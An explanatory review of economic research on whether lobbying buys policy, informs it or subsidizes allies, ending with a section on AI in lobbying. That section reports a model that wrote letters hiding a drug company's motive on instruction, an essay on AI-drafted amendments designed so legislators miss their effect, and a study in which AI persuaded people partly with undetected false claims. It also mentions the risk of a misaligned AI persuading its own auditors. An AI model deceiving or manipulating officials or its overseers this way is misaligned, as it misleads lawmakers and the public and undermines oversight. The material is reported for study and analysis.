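The copied text is also consistent with both accounts, because a senator could have used a lobbyist's wording either to save time on a provision they wanted or as a favor to get the contribution. McKay's evidence is still valuable because it covers the stage where Hall and Deardorff expected lobbying to have most of its effect.

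### Payments that no lobbying record shows

Hall and Deardorff argued that most campaign contributions are too small to buy much. But businesses could pay a politician in other ways, and Silvio Berlusconi's career offered an unusual chance to find such payments. He owned the Italian television company Mediaset and was prime minister three times between 1993 and 2009. A business that wanted to please him could buy advertising from Mediaset.

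DellaVigna, Durante, Knight and La Ferrara (2016) compared what companies in Italy spent on advertising when Silvio Berlusconi, who controlled the television company Mediaset, was in office and when he was not. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, companies shifted advertising to his channels while he was in power, but only in heavily regulated industries, which had the most to gain from a friendly government. The amounts came to hundreds of millions of euros. This was legal because Italy had no conflict-of-interest law against it.

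Neither persuasion nor subsidy explains this spending. A company that buys a commercial on a politician's channel gives him no information about policy and does none of his work. If his channels had become more attractive to advertisers while he was in office, companies in lightly regulated industries should have shifted their advertising there too. DellaVigna and colleagues infer that the companies wanted lenient regulation, but the study does not establish that they got anything for their money. Few politicians own a company that businesses can pay so easily, so the amounts are a poor guide to other countries.

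American companies may also use charitable giving as a less obvious way to seek political influence. In a 2018 study that Bombardini and Trebbi describe, Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and Trebbi examined how large corporations redirected their grants as political circumstances changed. They estimated that about $2.9 billion a year of this giving was political.

A related study of comments on proposed federal rules found that a nonprofit's comments became more similar to a company's soon after the company gave it money. When both commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was also more similar to the company's comment. The officials received information, but some of it may have come from an apparently independent nonprofit whose support the company had paid for. The nonprofit may also have believed what it wrote, and the company may have chosen it for that reason.

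### High returns and small effects

Kang's 2016 study of energy policy, the exchange model discussed earlier, shows how difficult it is to measure what lobbying achieves. Congress often takes a policy out of a failed bill and passes it in another, so Kang used software to identify the separate policies in 445 bills and traced what happened to each. Kang then grouped the industry into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewable energy.

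Bombardini and Trebbi report that Congress enacted about 1 percent of the policies that nobody lobbied on, compared with 24 percent of those on which two or more coalitions lobbied. Lobbying may not explain the whole gap, because groups may lobby mainly on policies that already have a good chance of passing. Allowing for this, Kang estimates that lobbying changes a policy's chance of passing by less than half a percentage point.

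A 0.4-percentage-point change in the chance of a $500 million policy is worth $2 million, so the groups could still earn high returns. Opposition does not explain why the effect was small, because lobbying changed little even when nobody was on the other side. Where groups did oppose each other, they canceled out about 40 percent of each other's spending.

If the estimates are right, they fit poorly with Tullock's picture of donors buying huge favors for almost nothing, because most of the time a lobbying group gets no favor. But Kang's model has no role for information, so it cannot test whether lobbying works through exchange or through information.

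Other studies of returns have the same limitation. Bombardini and Trebbi review work by de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) on universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are grants Congress directs to a named recipient. An extra dollar of lobbying brought in about $5 if a university's senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee, and perhaps $1 if not. The return might have been higher because legislators on those committees were selling earmarks, or because they wanted to help their local universities and were better able to use their proposals.

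Huneeus and Kim (2019) estimated that a 10 percent increase in a company's lobbying raises its revenue by 3 percent. They also estimated that federal lobbying lowers the productivity of the American economy by 22 percent, because less productive companies grow at the expense of others. This second estimate depends on a complex model of the whole economy. The harm could come from bought favors, from one-sided evidence or from free help that only some companies can afford to give.

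### A test that does not depend on whom groups lobby

Foster doubted that researchers could ever settle the dispute by checking whether lobbyists target their friends, because lobbying a friend may itself be a purchase. He proposed a test based on companies' interests, which are easier to observe than politicians' beliefs.

He proposed comparing companies that operate in one industry with companies that operate in several. Suppose a proposed policy would lower costs for renewable energy and raise them for oil. In the good case, it saves $3 for each unit of capital in renewables and costs $1 for each unit in oil. In the bad case, it saves $1 and costs $3. The company knows which case is true, but the politician doesn't.

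A company with all 10 of its units in renewables gains $30 in the good case and $10 in the bad one. It would praise the policy either way, so the politician learns nothing from the praise. A company with 5 units in each industry gains $10 in the good case and loses $10 in the bad one. It wants the policy only when the policy is good, so she can believe its praise. With these figures, a company is credible as long as neither industry accounts for more than three-quarters of its capital.

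The exchange model gives the opposite result. A company pays the politician to shift costs from one industry to another, and the payment rises with the square of the difference between its stakes in the two. A company with equal stakes in both pays nothing, because it would lose in one industry whatever it gained in the other.

| Units of capital in renewables and oil | Gain in the good case | Gain in the bad case | Can the politician believe it? | Payment in the exchange model (10 and 0 = 100) |
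|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | $30 | $10 | No | 100 |
| 8 and 2 | $22 | $2 | No | 36 |
| 5 and 5 | $10 | −$10 | Yes | 0 |

So if lobbying is persuasion, diversified companies should spend more on it. If it is exchange, they should spend less.

Foster tested this with nearly 110,000 annual observations of North American companies from 1999 to 2020. He measured how politically related each company's industries were, counting two industries as related if companies in them tended to lobby on the same issues. He used this measure because making both musical instruments and cars, for example, would not create the conflict of interest on which his theory depends.

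Politically diversified companies spent more on lobbying and were more likely to lobby at all. This also held within the same company across different years. Ordinary diversification, which ignores whether the industries are politically related, had no consistent effect. The abstract of the 2021 conference draft says that diversified companies spend less, but the results show the opposite, and the paper's conclusion depends on their spending more.

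He took this as evidence for persuasion and against exchange. He also counted it against the subsidy account, in which a company gains nothing from being unusually credible because an ally has no reason to doubt the lobbyist's information.

The test avoids the problem of identifying allies, but his measure shows only that two industries lobby on the same issues, not that they are on opposite sides. If both industries wanted the same tax credit, a company that operated in both would have twice the reason to want it, and would spend more whether it was buying the credit, arguing for it or helping its allies write it. The company might also save money by using the same lobbyists for both businesses. The result would be much stronger if it held only for industries whose interests conflict.

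### Predictions and findings

The table lists what the usual form of each account predicts, and the main exceptions. Several signs fit all three accounts, and the best evidence for an account often comes from an unusual setting.

| Observable sign | Exchange | Persuasion | Subsidy | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups lobby committed allies most | No, unless they are buying effort | No, unless allies might waver or will persuade others | Yes | Yes, on the House committee that Hall and Miler studied |
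| A lobbyist loses revenue when his senator leaves | Yes | Yes, if she trusted him | Yes, if he knew how to help her office | A 24 percent drop (Blanes i Vidal and colleagues) |
| Lobbyists follow politicians to new subjects | Yes | No, if they supply their own expertise | Partly, since political intelligence can move but policy analysis can't | Yes, mainly within the same party (Bertrand and colleagues) |
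| Politicians deal with more of the other party's lobbyists among specialists | No clear prediction | Yes | Yes, if they agree on the specific issue | About 26 percent of specialists and 17 percent of others (Bertrand and colleagues) |
| Clients pay more for connections than for expertise | Yes | No, unless connections create trust | No clear prediction | Yes, about twice the premium per report (Bertrand and colleagues) |
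| Known donors get more senior meetings | Yes | No clear prediction | Only if donations signal shared goals | Three to four times as often (Kalla and Broockman) |
| Lobbyists' text enters amendments | Yes, as a favor | Yes, if it changed a senator's mind | Yes | Yes, in some cases (McKay, in Schneier on Security) |
| Amendments pass more often when their backers contribute | Yes | No | No, unless the money went to existing allies | Yes, but the cause is uncertain (McKay, in Schneier on Security) |
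| Regulated companies pay a politician's own business while he is in power | Yes | No | No | Yes, in Italy (DellaVigna and colleagues, in Bombardini and Trebbi) |
| Companies in several politically related industries lobby more | No, if the industries' interests conflict | Yes | No clear prediction | Yes, but the measure does not identify conflicting interests (Foster) |

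## Theories in which information itself distorts policy, 1995 to 2025

While Foster and earlier researchers tried to separate lobbying that informs from lobbying that buys, theorists built models in which the two are hard to tell apart. In some models, a group pays for the chance to present true evidence. In others, officials make a worse decision even though they hear nothing false.

### Paying for a hearing

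Thomas Downey, a former congressman, said that money buys access "so you can make your case" but doesn't buy a position. On this view, a contribution lets a group present its evidence, and only that evidence changes the policy.

Susanne Lohmann and David Austen-Smith each published a model of access in 1995. In both, the politician can't check what a group tells her, so she believes only groups that contribute enough. This is costly signaling again, except that the politician keeps the money, so the contribution looks like a purchase.

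Cotton (2007), in *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access*, objects that the meeting has no effect in these models, because every group would make the same claim in it. He assumes that groups can present verifiable evidence in a meeting, and that the politician chooses whom to meet but lacks time to meet everyone. In his model, all the groups contribute, and the largest contributors get the meetings. The politician then picks the policy she thinks best for the public.

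Suppose the water company and the towns each have evidence with a strength between 0 and 1, every strength being equally likely. The right policy is the company's strength minus the towns' strength, and one unit of policy is worth $1 million to each side. The chair has time for one meeting. In equilibrium, a side whose evidence has strength *e* contributes, in millions of dollars,

*e* − *e*²/2

A company with a strength of 0.8 gives $480,000, and towns with a strength of 0.4 give $320,000. The company gets the meeting and proves its case. The chair never hears from the towns, but she can work out their strength from their contribution, so she correctly sets the policy at 0.4.

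The chair learns from the contributions only because a meeting might follow. If she met nobody, a group with weak evidence would gain as much from a large contribution as a group with strong evidence. She would then learn nothing from the money, and the groups would stop giving it.

Contributions improve policy here, unlike in "Protection for Sale", and limiting them does harm. If the law capped contributions at $250,000 in the example, both sides would give the maximum whatever they knew. The chair would meet one of them at random and assume that the other had evidence of average strength. She would set the policy at 0.3 after meeting the company and at 0.1 after meeting the towns.

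On average, each side gives about $333,000 and gets nothing back, because one side gains what the other loses. The chair collects about $667,000 for choosing the policy she wanted to choose anyway.

The model also depends on the chair knowing how rich each group is. Cotton's example is gun control, where politicians know that the National Rifle Association is well financed and its opponents are not, so they can allow for the difference. But suppose the towns cannot afford more than $300,000 and the chair doesn't know it. They give $300,000 whether their evidence is good or overwhelming, and unless they get the meeting, she treats them as an average group that gives that amount. A rich group with overwhelming evidence would pay more. Policy therefore leans toward rich groups, even though everything they tell her is true.

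A limit that everyone can afford removes this advantage, but Cotton finds that it usually leaves the politician worse informed. With the figures used here, the public can gain from such a limit only if the poor groups' budgets fall between about $250,000 and $261,000.

This favorable view of money in politics assumes that the chair ignores the money when she chooses the policy. When Cotton lets her choose what to sell, she earns more by selling policy, and she does so if she cares too little about the result. A limit can then help by making that trade less attractive.

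The size of contributions is also a problem for the idea that contributions reveal the strength of a group's evidence. Kalla and Broockman's experiment showed that donors do get better meetings, but if this idea were right, groups with strong cases would bunch at the legal limit, and few PAC contributions come near it. Either access is worth less than the limit to most of these donors or they give for other reasons.

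A politician who is short of time can also let a lobbyist decide who deserves her attention. *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers*, by Hirsch, Kang and colleagues, models a politician who must spend time to find out for herself whether a client's request suits her. The lobbyist already knows, and he charges the client a fee to vouch for the request.

Suppose a policymaker receives requests whose merits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and she wants to grant those above 60. The average request scores 50, so she refuses any request she hasn't investigated. A lobbyist who represents anyone who pays can't change her decision. But if he accepts only requests above 40, his clients' requests average 70, and she may grant them without investigating. A third of his clients, those with requests between 40 and 60, then get favors she would have refused if she had investigated.

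A lobbyist who cares only about money finds it hard to turn away clients with weak cases, because each one brings a fee, even though taking them on makes his word less credible. If he shares the politician's views or is her friend, he also loses something himself when she grants a bad request. He can therefore be more selective, and according to Hirsch and colleagues he earns more as a result.

Their data on lobbying for foreign interests fit this account. Lobbyists brought fewer clients to the politicians closest to them, and they charged more for contacting those politicians, as they would if clients were paying for trust. But the same pattern would appear if lobbyists could ask these politicians for only a few favors and saved them for the clients who paid most.

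Some groups can earn this trust without a lobbyist. Ellis and Groll, in *Who Lobbies Whom?*, find that groups whose issues are often prominent can lobby policymakers directly, because policymakers can reward their honesty with a good chance of future access. Even honest groups in this model are therefore trading information for access. Groups whose issues are rarely prominent have to hire a lobbyist.

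### Persuading through friends

Hall and Deardorff suggested that lobbyists might let their allies in the legislature do the persuading. Schnakenberg (2017) built a model around this idea in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*. In the model, if access to legislators is costly, groups prefer to give their information to allies, who use it to persuade less sympathetic colleagues.

*Persuasive lobbying with allied legislators* (Awad 2020) finds that a group's close allies in the legislature are the most willing to endorse its policy, but that allies who are too close can't persuade a majority of their peers.

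Suppose the contaminants in the water are equally likely to be a severe, moderate or slight danger. One senator wants the strict standard in all three cases. The committee chair wants it if the danger is severe or moderate. A third senator, who has the deciding vote, gains 3 from the standard if the danger is severe and loses 2 if it is not. If he knows nothing more, he expects to lose a third of a unit from the standard, so he votes no.

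The company shows its evidence to one of the other two senators, who then announces her position. The third senator learns nothing from the enthusiast's endorsement, since she would have given it anyway. An endorsement from the chair lets him rule out a slight danger, so he now expects to gain half a unit and votes yes.

The chair has told the truth, and on average he does better by listening to her. But if the danger is moderate, he has voted for a standard he would have opposed if he had seen the evidence himself, and the company had no reason to show him.

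Information can also leave every legislator worse off. Schnakenberg shows in *The downsides of information transmission and voting* that an expert can persuade voters to pass a proposal even when all of them would do better, on average, with no information. For example, suppose three districts are voting on a waste plant that will pollute one of them. That district will lose 3 and the other two will each gain 1, but only the expert knows which district will be polluted. Without his information, each district expects to lose a third of a unit, so all three vote no. If he truthfully names the district that will suffer, the other two vote yes. The plant passes whichever district he names, so before he speaks, each district can expect to lose by it.

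Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, argue that a legislator with little formal power can be very valuable to lobbyists if she can do this kind of persuading with colleagues who can block a policy. A count of contacts with powerful members would miss the lobbying of such legislators. Awad and Minaudier (2022), in *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure*, find that more pressure to finish quickly can make policymaking take longer, and that the extra time does not always produce better-informed policy.

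### Choosing what to research and what to fund

In Hall and Deardorff's theory, a lobbyist helps an allied policymaker do more of what she already wants to do. In Ellis and Groll's theory, the policymaker may be unsure what she wants. She and the lobby can each pay for research, and the lobby can also help pay the cost of passing a bill. The lobby wants the bill whether or not it is good policy.

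Suppose either side can commission a report on whether the company's bill is right for the country. A report is correct 80 percent of the time, and nobody can falsify or hide one. The chair cares mainly about making the right decision.

If she starts out 60 percent confident in the bill, she will commission one report herself and follow its recommendation, which gives the bill a 56 percent chance of passing. If the company commissions a report first and it is favorable, she passes the bill at once. If it is unfavorable, she becomes unsure enough to commission her own, and a favorable result restores her confidence to 60 percent, so she passes the bill. This second chance raises the bill's overall chance of passing to 72 percent. Ellis and Groll call this the insurance motive.

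If she starts out only 40 percent confident, a first report from the company has the opposite effect. An unfavorable report kills the bill, while a favorable one makes her commission a second. The bill passes only if both are favorable, so the company is better off leaving the research to her.

| Chair's initial confidence in the bill | Chance it passes without the company's report | Chance it passes with the report | Chance she decides correctly without it | Chance she decides correctly with it | Does the company commission it? |
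|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 72% | 80% | 83% | Yes, if it is cheap enough |
| 40% | 44% | 28% | 80% | 83% | No |

The company's report would improve her decision equally in both cases, but she gets it only when it helps the bill. Checking the accuracy of what the company submits would not reveal the problem, because those reports are honest and in the other case there is no report to check.

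The company's funding is similarly selective. If the chair can't afford both a report and the work of passing a bill, the company will cover the shortfall, but only after a favorable report. Because she can count on this help, she commissions reports that a chair with more money wouldn't. Some of these reports are useful, but if she also cares about getting money from the company, she may commission one even when she would have made a better decision without it.

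The company may even waste money on a report that tells her little, so that it has nothing left to subsidize further research that might change her mind. This spending differs from the costly signals in Potters and van Winden's model because it is meant to leave her less informed.

Ellis and Groll point out that an outsider could easily mistake the funding for a bribe. The chair does her research, changes her mind in the company's favor and then receives its help, which would look the same in the data as a payment for changing her mind. In the published version of the study, they identify five motives for informational lobbying, which makes it even harder to infer a motive from a lobby's spending.

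They describe how Merck promoted its vaccine against the human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. The company supplied policymakers with information, drafted legislation, mobilized physicians and female legislators, and ran marketing campaigns. Within a year, 24 states had proposed bills to require the vaccine for teenage girls. Policymakers admitted that they had relied mostly on Merck's efforts and resources.

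One defense of such help is that officials would often make worse decisions without it. Congress has fewer staff and holds more votes than it used to, and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, has grown longer. Lobbyists for Citigroup wrote 70 of the 85 lines of one House bill. Without them, an understaffed committee might have produced a worse bill or none at all, though one with enough staff might have written its own.

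The example supports part of this defense. A chair who is 40 percent confident that the bill is good and can't afford any research will reject it and be right 60 percent of the time. The company will pay for a report to change her mind, and if she follows it, she will be right 80 percent of the time. But if she is 60 percent confident and still has no research budget, she will pass the bill. She needs a report just as much, but the company won't pay for one because it could only turn her against the bill.

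### Hidden aims

A lobbyist may also supply less information when voters don't know what he wants. Li (2024), in *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision*, reaches this result in a model that makes the following assumptions:

- One lobbyist wants the same decision whatever the facts are.
- He designs his research in advance and can't misreport the result.
- Able politicians already know the right decision and make it. The others know only what his research tells them.
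- A politician wants to decide correctly and also wants the public to think she is able.
- The public sees her decision and later learns whether it was right, but it never sees the research.
- She always knows what the lobbyist wants, though the public may not.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the contaminants are a serious danger. The company wants a strict standard, so it designs research that always detects a serious danger but sometimes raises a false alarm. A chair who cares only about being right will follow the research as long as it raises a false alarm in no more than 43 percent of cases where the danger is slight.

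If the chair also cares about her reputation, and everyone knows what the company wants, she has a reason to resist. An able politician sometimes defies a lobbyist because she knows he is wrong, so a chair who defies him looks able. The company therefore has to offer better evidence to persuade her. If half of all politicians are able, and she values being known for certain as able as much as making the correct decision, the company can raise a false alarm in only 40 percent of those cases.

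Now suppose the public thinks the lobbyist is equally likely to want a strict standard or a loose one. A lobbyist who wanted a loose standard would hardly have to argue for it, since the danger is probably slight, so choosing a loose standard no longer looks like defiance. A strict standard that turns out to be right is now the more impressive choice. The company can raise a false alarm in 46 percent of cases and still get the standard it wants.

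The differences are small with these figures, but Li's result is about their direction. The public never gets more information, and may get less, when it does not know the lobbyist's aims. A politician who cares more about her reputation makes better decisions when the public knows those aims, but can make worse ones when it does not.

A company's name often doesn't reveal its aims. An established firm may lobby against a regulation because it is expensive, or for it because it would keep out competitors. Li therefore supports rules that make lobbyists disclose what they want, and reports that the European Parliament adopted a register of this kind in 2019.

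The case for disclosure is weaker if lobbyists can lie. Li cites a cheap-talk model by Li and Madarász (2008), in which hiding a lobbyist's bias can make him more credible and help the public. The 2024 model excludes that possibility by assuming he can't misreport his results. That assumption is reasonable for a lobbyist who expects to return often, but less so for one who doesn't.

### Regulators who depend on industry

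Legislators can usually find other sources of information, but an agency that wants to know how a plant runs or what a filter costs may have to ask the companies it regulates. In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) argue that the more an agency relies on companies for this information, the more likely it is to hand its rulemaking over to industry in practice.

Gailmard and Patty (2019) found that an agency can become partly captured without anyone buying influence. Companies tell more to an agency that wants roughly what they want, so an agency that needs their information has to move closer to their position.

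The public may even prefer a regulator who sympathizes with the company. In the earlier cheap-talk example, where the right standard was 0 or 10, the chair couldn't trust a company with a bias of 6, so she guessed and lost 25. Suppose a regulator who wants 2 more than the right level takes her place. The company wants only 4 more than the regulator does, so it tells the truth. The standard is then 2 or 12, and the public loses 4 instead of 25.

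Groll and O'Halloran's own model deals with pressure after an agency proposes a rule. The industry can weaken the proposal by submitting analyses, testifying, lobbying other officials or threatening to sue. This effort costs the industry money, and dealing with it is a burden on the agency. The final rule has a strictness of

*x* − *β*/(2*α*)

where *x* is the strictness the agency wants, *β* is the burden that each unit of industry effort puts on the agency, and *α* measures how expensive the effort is for the industry. If the formula gives a negative number, the industry gets no regulation at all.

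For an agency that wants a strictness of 10, with *α* = 1 and no outside shocks, the results are as follows.

| Burden on the agency per unit of effort (*β*) | Strictness the agency proposes | Industry's lobbying effort | Strictness of the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When lobbying imposes no burden, the agency proposes twice what it wants and lets the industry argue it down. At a burden of 20, the agency concedes in advance, and the industry gets everything without lobbying. Groll and O'Halloran suggest defining capture this way. This complicates research that measures influence by lobbying spending, because in the table the industry spends least where it has the most influence.

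Congress can compensate by choosing a tougher agency, but it has to know how large the burden is. If it wants a final strictness of 6 and the burden is 8, it should delegate to an agency that wants 10.

Even accurate information can be a burden when there is too much of it. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for the use of excessive information, and the work of processing it, to gain control over regulatory decisions. An American agency that proposes a rule generally must consider public comments and respond to the significant ones, or a court may overturn the rule. A company can submit hundreds of pages of accurate technical detail. The agency's staff must work through them, and groups with fewer experts may give up following the dispute.

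Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters later studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry had submitted about four-fifths of the comments and public interest groups about 4 percent. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) studied nearly 1,700 comments on other federal rules and found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. This does not show that the changes were bad, because business may have had the better technical arguments, but agencies had fewer opposing arguments to weigh against those from business.

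Opposing groups can correct a biased account if they have the resources and are independent of the side they are supposed to check. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Marianne Bertrand and four co-authors, casts doubt on that independence. Using federal rulemaking records from 2003 to 2016, they found that nonprofits' comments grew more like those of their corporate donors, and that a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company soon after the company gave it money.

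An agency that treated those nonprofits as independent sources would be misled even if the companies chose nonprofits that already agreed with them. Suppose an official thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then hears it from a company whose claims are right 80 percent of the time. She should be 80 percent confident in it. If an equally reliable nonprofit independently agrees, she should be 94 percent confident. If the nonprofit is repeating what its donor said, she should stay at 80 percent. She can't tell which figure is right without knowing about the grant, and such grants are legal and hard to trace.

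## AI systems and AI companies as suppliers of political expertise, 2023 to 2026

AI can enter lobbying in three ways. A lobbyist can use it as a tool, for example to find relevant bills or write letters. A company that makes AI can lobby over the laws that govern its products, usually through human lobbyists. And an AI-run organization could lobby over decisions its own systems had made. The first two already happen. Nay (2023) warned in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* that using AI as a tool could lead toward the third if companies left more of the work to their systems and checked less of it.

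### A language model writes to Congress

Nay, a researcher at Stanford's center for legal informatics, gave a language model the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a public company's description of its business. The model had to label the bill as relevant or irrelevant to the company, explain the label and rate its confidence. If it labeled the bill relevant, it then wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor requesting changes.

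The test used 485 pairs of bills and companies with known answers. Most of the bills were irrelevant to the company, so answering "no" every time would have been right in 70.9 percent of cases. OpenAI's newest model at the time, text-davinci-003, scored 75.1 percent, or about 20 more correct answers than always answering "no". The model before it scored 52.2 percent. The newer model's stated confidence was above 90 in 433 of the 485 cases, but it was right in only 79 percent of those, though Nay considered it fairly well calibrated.

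These scores are long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the letters are still instructive. One bill would have required Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. Writing for the drug company Alkermes, the model praised negotiation as a way to keep prices fair, which one would not expect from a drug company. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits, but to give broader reasons for them and not admit that they would benefit the company. The next letter supported the bill in principle and asked Medicare to consider the cost of researching, making and marketing the drug.

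A human lobbyist might have written much the same letter, and a sponsor who knows it comes from a drug company can allow for the motive. The low cost of such letters is a newer problem. In the earlier signaling example, if AI cut the water company's cost of lobbying from 30 to 3, the company would lobby whether or not the danger was serious, so the chair could no longer learn from its decision to lobby. She could still learn from evidence that AI does not make much cheaper to produce, such as laboratory tests of the water.

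Nay raised the possibility that cheaper lobbying could also help nonprofits and ordinary citizens, though he thought campaign donations arguably mattered more than anything his model could write. He was more worried that companies would save money by supervising their systems less, which he called a "slow creep" in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, an earlier post about the same test. Policy could then move away from what citizens want even if no AI system had strong goals of its own. Nay thought this would do further damage because he hoped AI systems would learn human values from the law, and the law becomes a less reliable record of those values if AI helps write it.

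### Drafting laws and amendments

Lawmakers have started using AI too. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, report that in 2023 lawmakers in Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI. The French government then built a model to help its parliament consider amendments. Soon after, 20 percent of US state legislative staffers said they used AI, and another 40 percent were considering it. These figures don't measure how good the results are.

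Schneier and Sanders think the effect depends on who controls the tool. A legislator who can use her own trustworthy AI tool to turn her principles into legal text has less need for lobbyists to draft it. If she uses AI mainly to write up what party leaders or interest groups want, she gives up her power to them.

In the subsidy model, the chair's own tool reduces the relative value of a lobbyist's help only if her output grows by a larger proportion than his. If the tool doubled what she could produce in each of her 100 hours, she would make 100 units of progress on the water bill instead of 50. A simple grant of 20 units from the lobbyist would then improve her progress by 10 percent, compared with 20 percent before. But if the lobbyist also doubled his output with a similar tool, his help would again improve her progress by 20 percent.

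*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, by the same writers on Schneier on Security, describes how lobbyists could use AI to produce small amendments for narrow interests, like those in McKay's study. The system would draft minor changes to a bill, predict whether a reader would notice that they mattered, and estimate how much each was worth to the client. It would then model legislators, agencies and outside groups as a network to work out whom to approach. A team of lobbyists can take weeks to produce and compare a few such amendments, whereas software could generate millions and keep the most profitable ones. One client could also lobby in many state and local legislatures at once.

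The essay called this hypothetical, although each part relied on existing methods. It predicted that humans would still supply the access and money, so groups that already had both would benefit most.

An amendment of this kind resembles a subsidy in that the legislator gets free text, but it does not fit Hall and Deardorff's assumption that a lobbyist has little reason to mislead an ally. The text is valuable to the client partly because the legislator does not notice what it does. The essay's example is a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to privacy advocates, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. A legislator who cared about privacy might have supported the bill anyway, but she would have wanted to know who was behind it and why.

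Schneier and Sanders do not expect software that detects AI-written text to help much, since lobbyists will revise the drafts. They suggest shorter bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and a rule that lobbyists publish within a few days what they asked for and why. If software can predict which changes a reader will miss, legislative staff could also use it to find those changes, provided they have time to look before the vote.

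### Out-arguing the experts

An AI system might also speak to people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or to AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

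Prizes of up to £1,000 gave most groups of human persuaders good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Some later returned for coaching, where they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own conversations.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
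|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead mainly to how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

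The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. In most of the persuasion models described earlier, the listener can adjust for a lobbyist's bias or check the evidence. These participants seem to have done little of either, though they had no particular reason to suspect a bias.

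Most of the effect faded, though that matters less to a lobbyist who needs a vote within the week. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable a few months later.

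Members of Congress may be harder to persuade than people taking online surveys. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. The human persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts. Lobbyists depend on that kind of trust, as Boehner's remarks suggested. The results therefore apply more to campaigns aimed at voters, whom legislators listen to, than to meetings in a senator's office.

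Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the risk that an AI system with the wrong goals could persuade the people who are supposed to audit it. The companies that build these systems could gain influence by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. A staffer who asks a chatbot to explain an AI bill may be getting help from a company that is lobbying on that bill.

### What the AI industry spends on lobbying

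*Generative Influence*, a study for Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26 percent of the total, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, the number rose from 1,672 to 6,110, and 82 percent of these jobs were for companies or their trade groups. The Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

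This count is broad. A lobbyist who mentioned AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles in one report counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, and the clients include health care, finance and defense companies. The count also misses some lobbying, because a company that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may be trying to get power for a data center.

Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and some of the largest increases came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such totals are rough. According to the method notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), which covers the first three quarters, they leave out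 what companies pay their own lobbyists and count the whole fee when a report lists AI among several issues. The $130 million is about 2.5 percent of the $5.3 billion that organizations spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but the larger figure includes in-house lobbying.

Tanglis and O'Grady claim that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. A count of lobbyists cannot show that, and the industry has not always won. In 2025 its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the ban was dropped from the bill at the last minute after Senate Republicans objected. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The industry may have bought his support or persuaded him, or he may have already agreed with it.

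The lobbyists say they sell knowledge. Bruce Mehlman told Bloomberg Government that he had spent his career "explaining Washington to Silicon Valley and Silicon Valley to Washington". But many also have connections. Tony Samp, who leads AI policy work at DLA Piper, a law firm whose clients include OpenAI, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. Some of the expertise may also be quite new. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, said that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had probably "rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. This fits the finding by Bertrand and colleagues that nonspecialists move into a subject when lobbying on it grows.

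### California's audit laws under each account

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for approving independent organizations as auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may audit AI systems for compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its support for both laws that day and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

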